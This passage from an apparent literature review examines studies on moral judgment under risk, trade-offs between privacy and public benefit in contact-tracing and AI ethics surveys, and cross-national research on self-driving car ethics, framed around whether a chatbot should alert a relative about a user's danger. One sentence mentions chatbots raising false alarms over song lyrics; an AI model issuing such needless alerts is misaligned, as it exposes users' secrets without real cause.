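People's choices depended heavily on how likely it was that anyone needed saving, while the probability of harming the people in the field made no significant difference. At the most favorable ratio, 93 percent of people would kill one person to save five from certain death, but only 44 percent would kill one person to remove a 1 percent risk of death for 500 people.

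An alert has the second structure, because it is certain to expose the user's secret while the danger may not exist. At 4 percent, Ruth alerts because she thinks the size of the benefit makes up for the low probability, and many of these participants rejected that kind of reasoning. They may want a more probable danger before they accept a certain harm. However, the low probabilities always came with large numbers of people, and participants may have failed to feel the difference between saving 5 and saving 500. This insensitivity can't fully explain the results, because it should also have made participants see a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people as much better than killing one person for certain, and they did not see it that way.

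The two papers' findings are not fully consistent. In the 2021 paper, people objected more to a plan the more likely it was to kill bystanders. In the 2023 paper, people gave about the same rating to one certain death and a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths. Perhaps the larger number of people at risk offset the lower probability, but neither paper tests this.

### "Might," "will" and 20 percent

*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Kortenkamp and Moore gave 140 college students dilemmas where killing one person could save many. In one version the outcomes "will" happen, and in the other they "might." The students rated the killing as less appropriate and less moral when the outcomes were uncertain. In a follow-up experiment, neither the lower expected value nor a wish to avoid the worst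 case fully explained the lower ratings.

So uncertainty appears to make people less willing to act. Yet *Moral judgments under uncertainty* (Song, Shou and colleagues, 2023) found that people prefer uncertain action to doing nothing. Its 549 American participants ranked three options in each of seven dilemmas. They could let five people die, kill one person knowing there was a 20 or 50 percent chance that the five would die anyway, or kill one person knowing only a range for that chance, such as 10 to 30 percent. Participants ranked both kinds of killing above inaction.

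Kortenkamp and Moore compared a sacrifice that will work with one that might, while Song and colleagues compared a sacrifice that might work with doing nothing. Both sets of results would fit someone who rates a certain rescue 8 out of 10, an uncertain one 6 and inaction 4. Song and colleagues found this order in a pilot study that included a sacrifice certain to save the five, and people strongly preferred that sacrifice to every other option.

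Other differences make the gap look wider than it is. "Might" gives no probability, and a student could reasonably take it to mean 10 percent. Kortenkamp and Moore's students also rated the killing as more appropriate than moral, so the choice of question alone can shift the answers. Song and colleagues used only dilemmas without physical force, such as diverting a train. People accept sacrifice more readily in these dilemmas than when they have to push someone.

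In a second study of 355 people, Song and colleagues raised the chance that the five would die even after the sacrifice to 80 percent. The expected number of survivors was then one whether or not anyone acted, but people still preferred to act. For a typical participant, the odds of ranking the sacrifice above inaction fell from about 11 to 1 in the first study to about 3.5 to 1 in the second. The researchers call the tendency to favor action over inaction commission bias. Earlier research on moral judgment has usually reported the opposite tendency, and the preference for action nearly disappeared in some of the dilemmas, so the finding needs to be replicated.

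It also seems to clash with the missile study, where people were less willing to act when the probability was low. The likely reason is that different things are uncertain in the two studies. In the dilemmas of Song and colleagues, the five will certainly die if nobody acts, but the sacrifice may not save them. In the missile study, it is uncertain whether anyone is in danger. This explanation fits a 2015 experiment that Shou and colleagues describe, in which most people who had been willing to kill one person to save five changed their minds as soon as the five were less than certain to die otherwise.

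People may therefore accept harm more readily from a rescue attempt that could fail than from a response to a danger that might not exist. No experiment has compared the two directly. If the pattern holds for privacy, users would forgive a chatbot for alerting a mother who turned out to be unable to help, but would be much less forgiving if the danger it reported turned out to be a scene in a novel.

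### Lives saved and lives lost

People can also judge the same risk differently when its description changes. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and people choose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Most take the sure option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths.

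*Moral judgments of risky choices* (Parkinson and Byrne, 2017) tested whether framing also affects how people judge someone else's decision. In the first experiment, 207 participants read that an official had chosen either the sure option or the gamble, and then imagined a good or bad outcome. When the outcome was good, they gave him more credit for the choice most people make under that wording, which is the sure option when the options are described in lives saved and the gamble when they are described in deaths. When the outcome was bad, they blamed him more for the less common choice. A second experiment found the same pattern among 173 people who knew the outcome. The effects were small, accounting for around 5 percent of the variation in the ratings.

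It is less clear whether framing matters in trolley-type dilemmas. Song and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 109 articles that found moderate framing effects in moral judgment, and a study that found none in trolley-type dilemmas after correcting flaws in earlier designs. In their first study, the wording didn't significantly change whether people preferred acting to doing nothing.

Whether the text counted deaths or survivors did change how people felt about unknown odds. They preferred a sacrifice with a vague chance of failure to one with an exact chance when the text counted deaths, but favored the two about equally when it counted survivors. Both results differ greatly from the ambiguity aversion that people show with Ellsberg's urns. Rowe and Voorhoeve, who defend ambiguity aversion, can't easily appeal to popular opinion if that opinion depends on whether the question counts deaths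 or survivors.

### When people don't believe the scenario

Participants often don't accept the probabilities they read, although the argument so far rests on the assumption that they do. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, asked 112 people about one of two cases. In the first, a truck driver can swerve into a bystander or hit a car with five people in it. In the second, someone can push an innocent man off a cliff or let a gangster shoot five hostages. About 82 percent thought sacrificing one person was morally better in the truck case, compared with 47 percent in the hostage case.

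The usual explanation is that pushing someone feels worse than turning a wheel, but participants also doubted that the stated outcomes would happen. In a second study, 401 people read descriptions that explicitly stated who would die and who would survive under each choice. On average, they still put the chance of the stated deaths at only 77 percent and the chance of the stated survivals at 54 percent. According to the paper's regression, they thought that sacrificing one person would save the five about 74 percent of the time in the truck case but only 40 percent in the hostage case, where they had good reason to doubt the gangster's promise.

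People could have made up these estimates afterwards to justify their choices. Shou and Song tested this by giving some participants a third option in which nobody dies. About nine in ten chose it, so they had no sacrifice to justify, and their estimates were similar to everyone else's.

These beliefs may explain much of the difference between the two cases. Shou and Song report that almost everyone's own estimates favored the sacrifice, even among people who rejected it, and they conclude that beliefs are only part of the explanation. However, the formula printed in the paper subtracts some of the expected survivors where it should add them. With the sign corrected, the average estimates give 3.9 expected survivors for sacrificing one person in the truck case and 1.9 for doing nothing. In the hostage case, they give 2.1 and 2.0. An average participant who cared only about the number of survivors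 would then strongly favor swerving and be almost indifferent about pushing, which is fairly close to how people actually answered.

In older studies, psychologists often took a refusal to kill one person to save others as a sign of rule-based morality, and a willingness to do it as a sign of concern for consequences. But someone who refuses to push a man off a cliff may care only about consequences and doubt that the push would save anyone. Some apparent differences in values may therefore be different estimates of whether the sacrifice would work.

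The doubt doesn't explain everything, though. Shou and colleagues asked 84 people about 18 standard dilemmas. On average, they gave switching a trolley to another track an 84 percent chance of saving the five, and pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley a 69 percent chance. In a second experiment with 272 people, half read that the outcomes "will" happen and half read that they had a "100%" chance. The "100%" wording raised support for the sacrifice from 78 to 82 percent in the switch case and from 36 to 43 percent in the footbridge case, so the gap between the cases shrank only from 43 points to 39. Some people may have doubted the "100%" as well, but most of the reluctance to push probably has another cause.

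Shou and Song suggest a role for protected values, which people refuse to trade for other things, such as money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such exchanges taboo trade-offs. Anyone who held such a value absolutely would reject a small chance of violating it as firmly as a certain violation. Few participants seem to think about killing this way. In the 2023 study of the terrorist attack, 48 percent would kill one person to save two, but 81 percent would accept a 2 percent chance of killing him. These groups had only about 27 people each, but the difference is large. Confidentiality might work differently, since some people may consider a promise of secrecy broken once a stranger can read the conversation, even if no one does.

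Disbelief also affects the newer experiments. A participant who reads that a missile has a 1 percent chance of hitting 500 people may round the risk down to zero, and one who reads that a bystander's risk will rise to 95 percent may treat the bystander's death as certain. Their answers would then depart from the expected value based on the stated probabilities, but not from the expected value based on the probabilities they believe.

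The same mistake could easily occur in a survey about chatbots. Suppose a researcher tells Ruth that a user has a 4 percent chance of being in danger, and she says the system should stay silent. Using the threshold formula, the researcher concludes that Ruth thinks alerting about a real danger does less than 24 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. In fact she thinks it does 99 times as much good, which puts her threshold for alerting at 1 percent. She chose silence because she had read about chatbots that raise false alarms over song lyrics, and so privately put the chance of danger at half a percent. The researcher would have found this out by asking her how likely she thought the danger was.

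## Choice experiments that trade privacy against public benefit

Economists and market researchers use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options with varied features. Researchers work out from those choices how much weight each feature carries, which reveals more about people's values than a single verdict does. Several such experiments deal with privacy directly, but they mostly concern medical software, bank loans and pandemic apps, so they bear on the alert case only by analogy.

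### How choices become weights

Suppose people choose between two AI systems, A and B, each with a short list of features. The method assumes that each system has some value to the person choosing, and that part of this value depends on the listed features:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the system has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is the weight of that feature. The rest of the value comes from things the researchers can't see, such as a misread line or a private dislike of some word, and they treat it as random. Under the usual assumption about this random part, the probability that someone picks A is

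P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]

In this formula, called the logit formula, the constant e is raised to the power of each system's V, and A's probability of being chosen is its share of the total. If the two systems have the same V, each has a 50 percent chance. If A's V is higher by 0.15, its chance is 54 percent, and if it is higher by 1, its chance is 73 percent. A computer then searches for the weights that make people's actual choices most probable.

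The size of a weight depends partly on how consistently people answer. Someone with firm values who clicks carelessly will seem to have small weights for everything. The ratio between two weights is more informative, because carelessness shrinks both. A researcher could show Ruth pairs of alert systems that differ in how many false alarms they raise and how many dangers they miss. The researcher could then work out from her choices how much more a missed danger counts for her than a false alarm, perhaps 99 times as much, without asking her to name the ratio.

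### Eleven principles in four countries

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, applied the method to 829 people in the United States, Germany, China and Australia. Each participant imagined an AI system that either helped to diagnose and treat them, assessed their bank loan application, or taught them. They then made 11 choices, each between two systems. Each system displayed four of 11 ethical principles from a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, and a few bullet points explained each principle.

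The table shows the weights for the whole sample, then for four groups that the researchers identified from participants' choices.

| Principle | Everyone | Ethically disengaged (47%) | Balanced moderates (32%) | Privacy-centric (13%) | Safety-conscious (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.57 | 0.67 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.176 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Transparency | 0.155 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
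| Trust | 0.150 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 0.144 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 2.08 |
| Responsibility | 0.124 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Dignity | 0.077 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Beneficence | 0.076 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Sustainability | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Solidarity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

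Every system displayed exactly four principles, so the choices show only how much more people want one principle than another. The researchers therefore set solidarity's weight to zero and measured the other ten principles against it.

Privacy has three times the weight of beneficence, but this does not show that people strongly prefer privacy to public benefit. If two systems are otherwise alike and one offers privacy while the other offers beneficence, the formula predicts that only 54 percent of people will choose privacy. Beneficence in this experiment also mostly means good done to the user. The bullet points described a system that does good for users, improves well-being and happiness, and fosters socio-economic opportunity. (The German version put these under the heading *Gemeinwohl*, the common good, but Germans gave the principle no more weight than anyone else.) Solidarity, which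 included social cohesion and a social safety net, is closer to societal benefit. It came last, but no participant had to give up privacy to prevent a death or an infection.

Preferences varied by country. Privacy had a weight of 0.076 in China, 0.153 below the overall average, and 0.372 in Australia, 0.135 above it. The weight on avoiding harm was also lower in China (0.039) than in Australia (0.361). Americans differed significantly from the average only in caring more about trust, and Germans didn't differ significantly on anything.

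The setting also affected how people weighed the principles. Avoiding harm gained 0.150 in the medical setting and lost 0.093 in the loan setting, where fairness gained 0.114 and became the most popular principle. In education, people cared somewhat less about fairness, transparency and avoiding harm. Carroll and colleagues report no significant shift in the weight of privacy, even though medical records would seem to need more privacy than lessons.

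### Individuals and nations

Carroll and colleagues found the four groups with a latent class model, which sorts people by their choices and ignores where they live. It fits the data better than the model based on country and setting, scoring 12,148 against 12,660 on a standard measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity (lower is better). The simplest model, which gives everyone the same weights, scores 12,403. By this measure, adding country and setting made the model worse, although the researchers found in their own test that the two together improve the fit significantly.

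This comparison is a little unfair to nationality. A model that can group people however it likes will pick up differences from any source, including national ones. A better test is whether the groups fall along national lines. Adding the paper's country effects to its averages gives these approximate shares:

| Group | United States | Germany | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 50% | 40% | 64% | 35% |
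| Balanced moderates | 29% | 30% | 26% | 27% |
| Privacy-centric | 16% | 15% | 8% | 21% |
| Safety-conscious | 5% | 14% | 3% | 17% |

An Australian participant is almost three times as likely as a Chinese participant to be in the privacy-centric group, but all four groups appear in every country. Two Australians picked at random would belong to different groups about 73 percent of the time, slightly more often than an Australian and a Chinese participant (68 percent).

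The size of the differences also suggests that individual differences matter more than nationality, at least among these four countries. When the choice is between privacy and beneficence, the country weights predict that Australians will choose privacy 55 percent of the time and Chinese participants 51.5 percent. The corresponding figures are 82 percent for the privacy-centric group and 50 percent for the disengaged group. The whole sample's slight lean toward privacy, at 54 percent, comes mostly from the privacy-centric eighth, and that average describes few people well.

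One reason for caution about these results is that the study's models explain very little of what people chose. On average, the model with a single set of weights gave the chosen option a probability of about 51 percent, and the class model about 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. The paper calls the first model's fit acceptable, which overstates how well it fits. The average weights are still fairly precise, because 829 people made more than 9,000 choices, but they are nearly useless for predicting what a particular person will pick.

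The "ethically disengaged" label is also doubtful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this group trusts institutions to oversee AI, because responsibility was the only principle to which it gave significant weight. That weight is 0.10, enough to raise the probability of choosing a system from 50 to 52.5 percent. People who had grown bored by the time they reached the eleventh screen would produce similar numbers. So would people who cared strongly and equally about all 11 principles, because every system offered exactly four, which gave them no reason to prefer either one.

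The Chinese results are harder to interpret. Participants in China came from the online panel Credamo, while those in the other three countries came from another, Prolific. If Credamo's members answered less attentively, most of their weights would shrink, and most of them are small. Inattention alone wouldn't change the order of the principles, so it wouldn't explain why fairness and transparency rank ahead of privacy in China, but those gaps are small enough to be chance. Translation may also have affected the results. The Chinese heading for non-maleficence, 无恶意, means something like "no malice," a weaker promise than the German "no harm."

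The researchers also tried a mixed logit model, which lets weights vary from person to person, but it fitted worse than the plain logit. The plain logit is the special case of a mixed logit in which everyone has the same weights, so the mixed model's best fit should be at least as good. The most likely explanation is a problem in the estimation, and the result shouldn't count as evidence that people's weights are alike.

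Finally, the choices involved no probabilities. Participants compared systems "designed" to be safe or private without being told how often the design would fail, so their weights can't supply B or C for the threshold formula.

### Who gets the data, and why

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting depends on whom the data are about, who sends them, who receives them, what kind of data they are, and the conditions under which they move (Gerdon 2024, *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*). The theory implies that Carroll and colleagues left out most of what people care about when they described privacy as a feature that a system either has or lacks.

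The theory predicts that a person places no fixed value on privacy, and will accept or reject a disclosure depending on who receives the data, what the data are and why the recipient wants them. A chatbot sending a user's worrying message to a crisis counselor would therefore be a different disclosure from sending it to the user's father. *Apps Against the Spread* (Utz, Becker and colleagues, 2020) mentions a study in which people were more comfortable sharing phone sensor data with their doctors than with their families.

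The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the prediction on a large scale. In 2020, governments introduced contact-tracing apps, which recorded when phones were near each other and warned people who had been near someone infected. Centralized apps sent these records to a server where health authorities could study them, while decentralized apps kept them on people's phones, which protected privacy better but gave the authorities less information.

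*Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zhang, Kreps and colleagues, 2020) reports a June 2020 experiment in which each participant read a news article about a hypothetical app with randomly chosen features. The article stated that decentralized storage protected data better but left health authorities less able to analyze it. Among 1,883 smartphone owners, decentralized storage raised the stated likelihood of downloading the app by 5.4 percentage points. None of the other five features made a significant difference, including who developed the app (Apple and Google, a federal health agency, the state government or a university).

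A British experiment from the month before seems to contradict this. Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, asked 1,504 people to choose between two apps, five times each. People chose a centralized app run by the National Health Service in 56 percent of the comparisons where it appeared, a decentralized app in 48 percent, and a centralized app run by the government in 46 percent. Reading a warning about data breaches beforehand did not significantly change which kind of storage they chose.

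Contextual integrity can explain the difference between the two countries. The British participants knew who would hold the data, and central storage was the most popular option when the health service held it and the least popular when the government did. The Americans read about a central server and about who had developed the app, but weren't told who would keep their records. Horvath and colleagues conclude that trust in the health service outweighed concern about privacy, and the ten-point gap between two equally centralized systems supports this conclusion. Even so, the United Kingdom released a decentralized app that September, according to *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic*.

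Another weakness of the American result is that many participants misunderstood the app. On average, they answered only 3.2 out of five questions about it correctly, although they could look back at the article. Nearly a third thought the app would send them the names of infected people, which no version did. Misunderstanding wasn't linked to unwillingness to download the app, but many people were evidently judging it partly on features it didn't have.

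Utz and colleagues used contextual integrity to design a larger survey of about 1,000 people each in Germany, the United States and China. Between June and August 2020, each participant rated ten hypothetical apps that varied in their purpose, the data they collected, who received it and other features. Contact-tracing apps received favorable ratings 37 percent of the time in Germany, 32 percent in the United States and 80 percent in China. Apps that enforced quarantine were less popular in all three countries.

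Participants in all three countries were less willing to use an app that sent data to private companies. Sending data to the police deterred German and American participants but made no significant difference in China. Germans and Americans also disliked apps that could identify them, while Chinese participants slightly preferred such apps.

These results agree with the low weight on privacy that Carroll and colleagues found in China. Because they come from a different panel, carelessness is a less likely explanation. They may reflect recent experience more than culture, though. About 60 percent of the Chinese participants already used a pandemic app, compared with 4 percent of the Germans and 7 percent of the Americans. China used health codes to decide who could travel or enter a building, so an app that identified its user had an obvious use. About a quarter of the Chinese participants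 who answered a question about the apps' drawbacks still mentioned privacy. Only one mentioned government surveillance, compared with 174 Germans, but people in China may have been reluctant to write that in a survey.

### How much benefit buys how much data

A Japanese study comes closest to measuring how much public benefit people want in exchange for giving up privacy. In October 2022, Bito, Hayashi and colleagues asked 500 people to rank nine versions of an app run by the health ministry (*Survey of Citizens' Preferences for Combined Contact Tracing App Features*, 2024). The versions differed in what the ministry could do with personal data, how much the app would reduce infections, what health services the user would get, and how large a discount coupon came with it.

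The researchers summarize the results as importance scores that add up to 100, each measuring the gap between the best and worst versions of a feature. The ministry's rights over the data scored 42.6, public benefit 29.5, the user's own health benefits 22.7 and money 5.3. Privacy again ranks first, but only because the worst version of the data rights let the ministry use personal data for advertising. Without that version, the same arithmetic gives data rights about 21 and public benefit about 41.

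The underlying weights are more useful than the scores. Letting the ministry use personal data for infection control, compared with giving it no access, lowered an app's value by 0.190. Halving both infections and hospitalizations, compared with an unknown effect, raised it by 0.374. On average, then, these participants would accept that use of their data in exchange for that reduction in illness. Letting the ministry use the data for broad purposes, including advertising, lowered the value by 0.539, more than the largest public benefit on offer could offset. Another 500 people ranked versions of an app run by an online retailer, and their weights lead to the same two conclusions.

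This fits contextual integrity well, because whether participants accepted the trade depended on how the data would be used. However, they weren't a representative sample of Japan, and "expected to cut infections by half" is optimistic for any app. The ranking also doesn't measure how people weigh privacy against a benefit to one person. For example, someone might share their location to halve a nation's infections but refuse to let a chatbot tell their sister about one bad night.

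These experiments mostly leave out risk, but Utz and colleagues describe an exception, in which Kaptchuk and colleagues surveyed 789 Americans about contact-tracing apps that varied in accuracy and privacy. Missed exposures discouraged people more than false alarms or privacy risks did, which suggests a fairly low threshold for sending infection alerts. But a false alarm from a contact-tracing app goes to the user, who may stay home for a few days unnecessarily, while a false alarm from a chatbot reveals the user's secret to someone else.

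### The same questions after the emergency

Attitudes during a pandemic may not last, so Gerdon ran a survey experiment twice, in December 2022 and May 2023, in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. About 1,700 people took part in the first round and 1,800 in the second, with 1,110 taking part in both. Each rated how appropriate it would be to use four kinds of data for a public purpose. The data could go to university researchers, researchers at an internet company or, except for social media data, a public agency. People might have to opt in, be able to opt out, or also have an ethics board decide on each request.

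The kind of data mattered most. People were generally most willing to allow the use of health data, such as patient records for studying diseases, and less willing to share location data. This is surprising if privacy concerns depend on sensitivity, and Gerdon did find that people who considered a type of data more sensitive were less willing to allow its use. Purpose probably explains the result, since many people see studying diseases as a good use of health records. The experiment can't confirm this, because it paired each kind of data with different purposes. The patient records also had names and addresses removed, which wouldn't be possible for a use such as alerting a relative.

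Who received the data mattered less than Gerdon expected. People did not consistently prefer public bodies to companies, and Germans were less favourable towards public agencies than the British or Spanish were. National culture also explained little. The British were the most accepting of data sharing, although they might have been expected to guard their data most closely, because a widely used index rates the United Kingdom as the most individualistic of the three countries and Spain as the least.

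Most attitudes changed little between the two rounds, but in the United Kingdom, for example, people became less willing to let companies use health data and more willing to let universities use it. Even after Gerdon accounted for the details of each scenario, people who agreed that society's benefit can justify invading individual privacy were more accepting across the scenarios, and people with strong privacy concerns were less accepting.

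That last finding limits what contextual integrity can explain. Context changes people's answers, as the theory predicts, but people also bring a general disposition to each case. The theory is also hard to refute, because it doesn't predict which recipients or purposes a society will favor. It is more useful for deciding what a survey should specify than for predicting the results.

### What people say and what they do

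All of these studies asked people what they would do. For *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, Altmann and colleagues surveyed people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States before any of those countries had an app. According to Utz and colleagues, 75 percent said they would install one. In *Exploring Privacy and Incentives Considerations in Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, Ayalon, Turjeman and Redmiles (2023) collected actual adoption figures from about a month after launch, which were 19 percent in Germany, 12 percent in Italy and 3 percent in France. Iceland had one of the higher rates, at 38 percent.

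Some of the gap has causes other than overstated willingness. More people may have installed the apps later, and the survey admitted only people who had passed a comprehension check. But these can't account for the whole difference between 75 percent and 3 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that participants may also overstate their willingness because they sense what researchers hope to hear.

Carroll and colleagues point to a gap in the opposite direction, the privacy paradox, in which people who say they value privacy keep using services that put it at risk. So people do less than they say they would both to protect their data and to share it for the public good. One possible explanation is that someone can value privacy in general but find a particular service acceptable. That may resolve part of the paradox, but it doesn't explain the gap in contact tracing, where the surveys described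 a specific app and people still didn't install it.

A simpler explanation for both gaps is that people tend to do whatever takes the least effort, which means staying on a familiar platform and not installing a new app. The Chinese health codes ran inside WeChat and Alipay, which most people already had on their phones, and Utz and colleagues say this helped the codes spread quickly. In a German survey they describe, convenience had the strongest effect on people who were undecided about installing an app.

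Stated preferences can be misleading about money. Discount coupons had the lowest importance score in the main part of the Japanese survey. Yet Ayalon and colleagues cite two field studies in Germany in which paying people between €1 and €10 increased installations of the real app. Japan and Germany may differ, but people may also be reluctant to admit that a few euros would sway them.

The wording of a question can also make privacy look more decisive than it is. When Utz and colleagues asked Germans about the drawbacks of pandemic apps, 40 percent of those who answered mentioned privacy, but about 11 percent of German non-users gave it as a reason for not using one. For Americans, the figures were 44 and 14 percent. Many people hadn't installed an app because they thought none was available, which was often true at the time, and others saw no need for one.

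Japan's official app, COCOA, collected very little personal information, close to what people surveyed there said they wanted, but only about 12 percent of them were using it. A chatbot's alert feature could have the same problem if users had to switch it on themselves. Many might approve of it in a survey but never get around to naming a relative to be alerted.

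## Cross-national studies of self-driving cars

Chinese, German and American participants judged the same pandemic apps very differently. Countries might disagree less about physical danger, since nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash, but two research projects on self-driving cars give opposite impressions of whether they do. In the Moral Machine, participants chose whom a car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone, and countries fell into three groups with different priorities. In a later study, participants said where a car should drive in ordinary traffic, and their answers hardly differed between countries.

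### Forty million decisions about whom to spare

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe an online game they launched in June 2016. Players saw a self-driving car that would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, and players clicked on the outcome they preferred. The game eventually ran in ten languages and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

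A session had 13 scenarios. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The program also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Because so much varied at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each feature by averaging over all the others. For age, the effect is

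P(spared if young) − P(spared if old) = 0.49

In scenarios that set young people against old people, exactly one group survives, and players spared the young about 75 percent of the time. Their other two strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Players also favored women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. They had a moderate preference for pedestrians who were crossing legally and a weak one for pedestrians over passengers.

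The preference for the young conflicts with the rules that a German government ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid cars to distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues warn that governments adopting such a rule will have to explain it and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, but they don't conclude that the commission was wrong.

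About 493,000 players also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These traits affected the strength of players' preferences but never reversed one. Men and women both favored female characters, for instance, but women did so more strongly. Older and younger players alike tended to spare the young.

That result describes group averages, so individuals could still disagree a lot. A score of 0.49 could mean that every player spares the young three times out of four, or that three players in four always spare the young and the fourth always spares the old. Carroll and colleagues' study of AI principles found groups of people with very different priorities inside every country, and the same could be true of the Moral Machine's players.

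### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster. Players in the Southern cluster also favored women and fit people unusually strongly, and cared less than the others about sparing humans over pets. All three clusters favored lawful pedestrians about equally.

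Some of these differences correlate with features of the societies. Players in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. Players in individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives, while those in collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for the young. Awad and colleagues think the split between individualistic and collectivistic countries may be an important obstacle to a universal machine ethics.

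The differences between countries look larger than they are because the clusters rest on standardized scores, which measure how far a country is from the average country relative to how much countries usually vary. If countries vary little, a small gap gets a large score. In the paper's charts, most countries' unstandardized scores for sparing the young lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, which means players spared the young roughly 70 percent of the time at the low end and 80 percent at the high end. A car that favored the young would match the average player at both ends.

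Some of the variation is also noise. If 100 players from a small country each finished one session, that country's age score would have a standard error of about 0.06, which is large compared with a range of 0.4 to 0.6. But chance can't explain the whole pattern, because the clusters broadly match an existing map of world cultures. The clusters also appeared among players who looked only at the pictures, so translation didn't cause them.

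### Objections to the crash dilemmas

Awad and colleagues concede that their players volunteered and may not represent their countries. They suggest that the players resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people most likely to buy self-driving cars first. That defense is reasonable if the aim is to study likely buyers, but the cars' decisions also affect pedestrians.

The forced choice is a more serious problem. A player who thinks a car should ignore age cannot express that view. Players also cannot ask the car to choose at random, an option that *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (2025) considers alongside sacrificing and protecting the system's user. Someone who rejects age discrimination on principle and someone who has never thought about it would both score near zero.

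Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, reviews the philosophical criticism and finds that almost all of it includes the complaint that the scenarios leave out risk. The Moral Machine assumes that the car can determine with certainty who is a child and who will die. Himmelreich adds that a car with enough control to choose its victims could probably avoid the crash, and Davnall argues that a car facing an unavoidable crash should always brake hard. Both arguments are persuasive about a single dramatic crash, but the choice of how much room to leave a cyclist still affects who dies, because if a million cars pass a little too closely, some of them will hit one.

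Another critic, Grunwald, sat on the German ethics commission. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* ("Which ethics should autonomous cars follow?"), he accuses the researchers of the naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring what cars ought to do from what people prefer. The accusation is only partly fair, because Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy. But they also look forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled on them.

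### Where a car should drive

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues for studying ordinary driving rather than trolley problems, because a car constantly distributes risk among other road users. Google has patented a car that moves away from a truck on one side even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. Engineers usually try to minimize the probability of a collision. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked whether people would rather balance that probability against the collision's severity.

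Their survey of 1,807 people in Germany, representative by age, gender and state, tested this with a picture of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users. Participants slid the car left or right to where they thought it should be. Moving it closer to one vehicle makes it more likely to hit that vehicle. A collision is very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and its total probability is lowest in the middle.

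Suppose the yellow car is empty, the car on the left has five people in it and the car on the right has one. If the yellow car stays in the middle, its chance of hitting each car might be 10 in a million. Moving to the right could lower the chance of hitting the car on the left to 5 in a million and raise the chance of hitting the car on the right to 20 in a million. Over a million such trips, expected collisions would rise from 20 to 25, but expected deaths would fall from 60 to 45.

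On average, participants moved the yellow car away from the vehicle with more people in it, and moved it further when the imbalance was greater. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, though that difference may be due to chance.

It made no significant difference whether participants imagined the yellow car as empty or with themselves inside. This was unexpected because Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather buy a car that protects its passengers. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the German result, because in a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92 percent knew that the middle was the safest place for the yellow car.

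Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when the sacrifice is a small risk rather than certain death. This is plausible, but their survey asked where the car *should* drive, and the earlier conflict appeared mainly when people said what they would buy. A respondent might move the yellow car to the right in the survey and still pay more for a car that stays in the middle.

A self-driving car may be able to protect others with only a small increase in its own risk. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a car that minimized either its own risk or the average of its own risk and everyone else's. Minimizing the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk per other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A car that considered only the others produced the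 most risk overall. The other vehicles in the simulation didn't react to the car, so the figures for real traffic could be quite different.

### Eight countries, one answer

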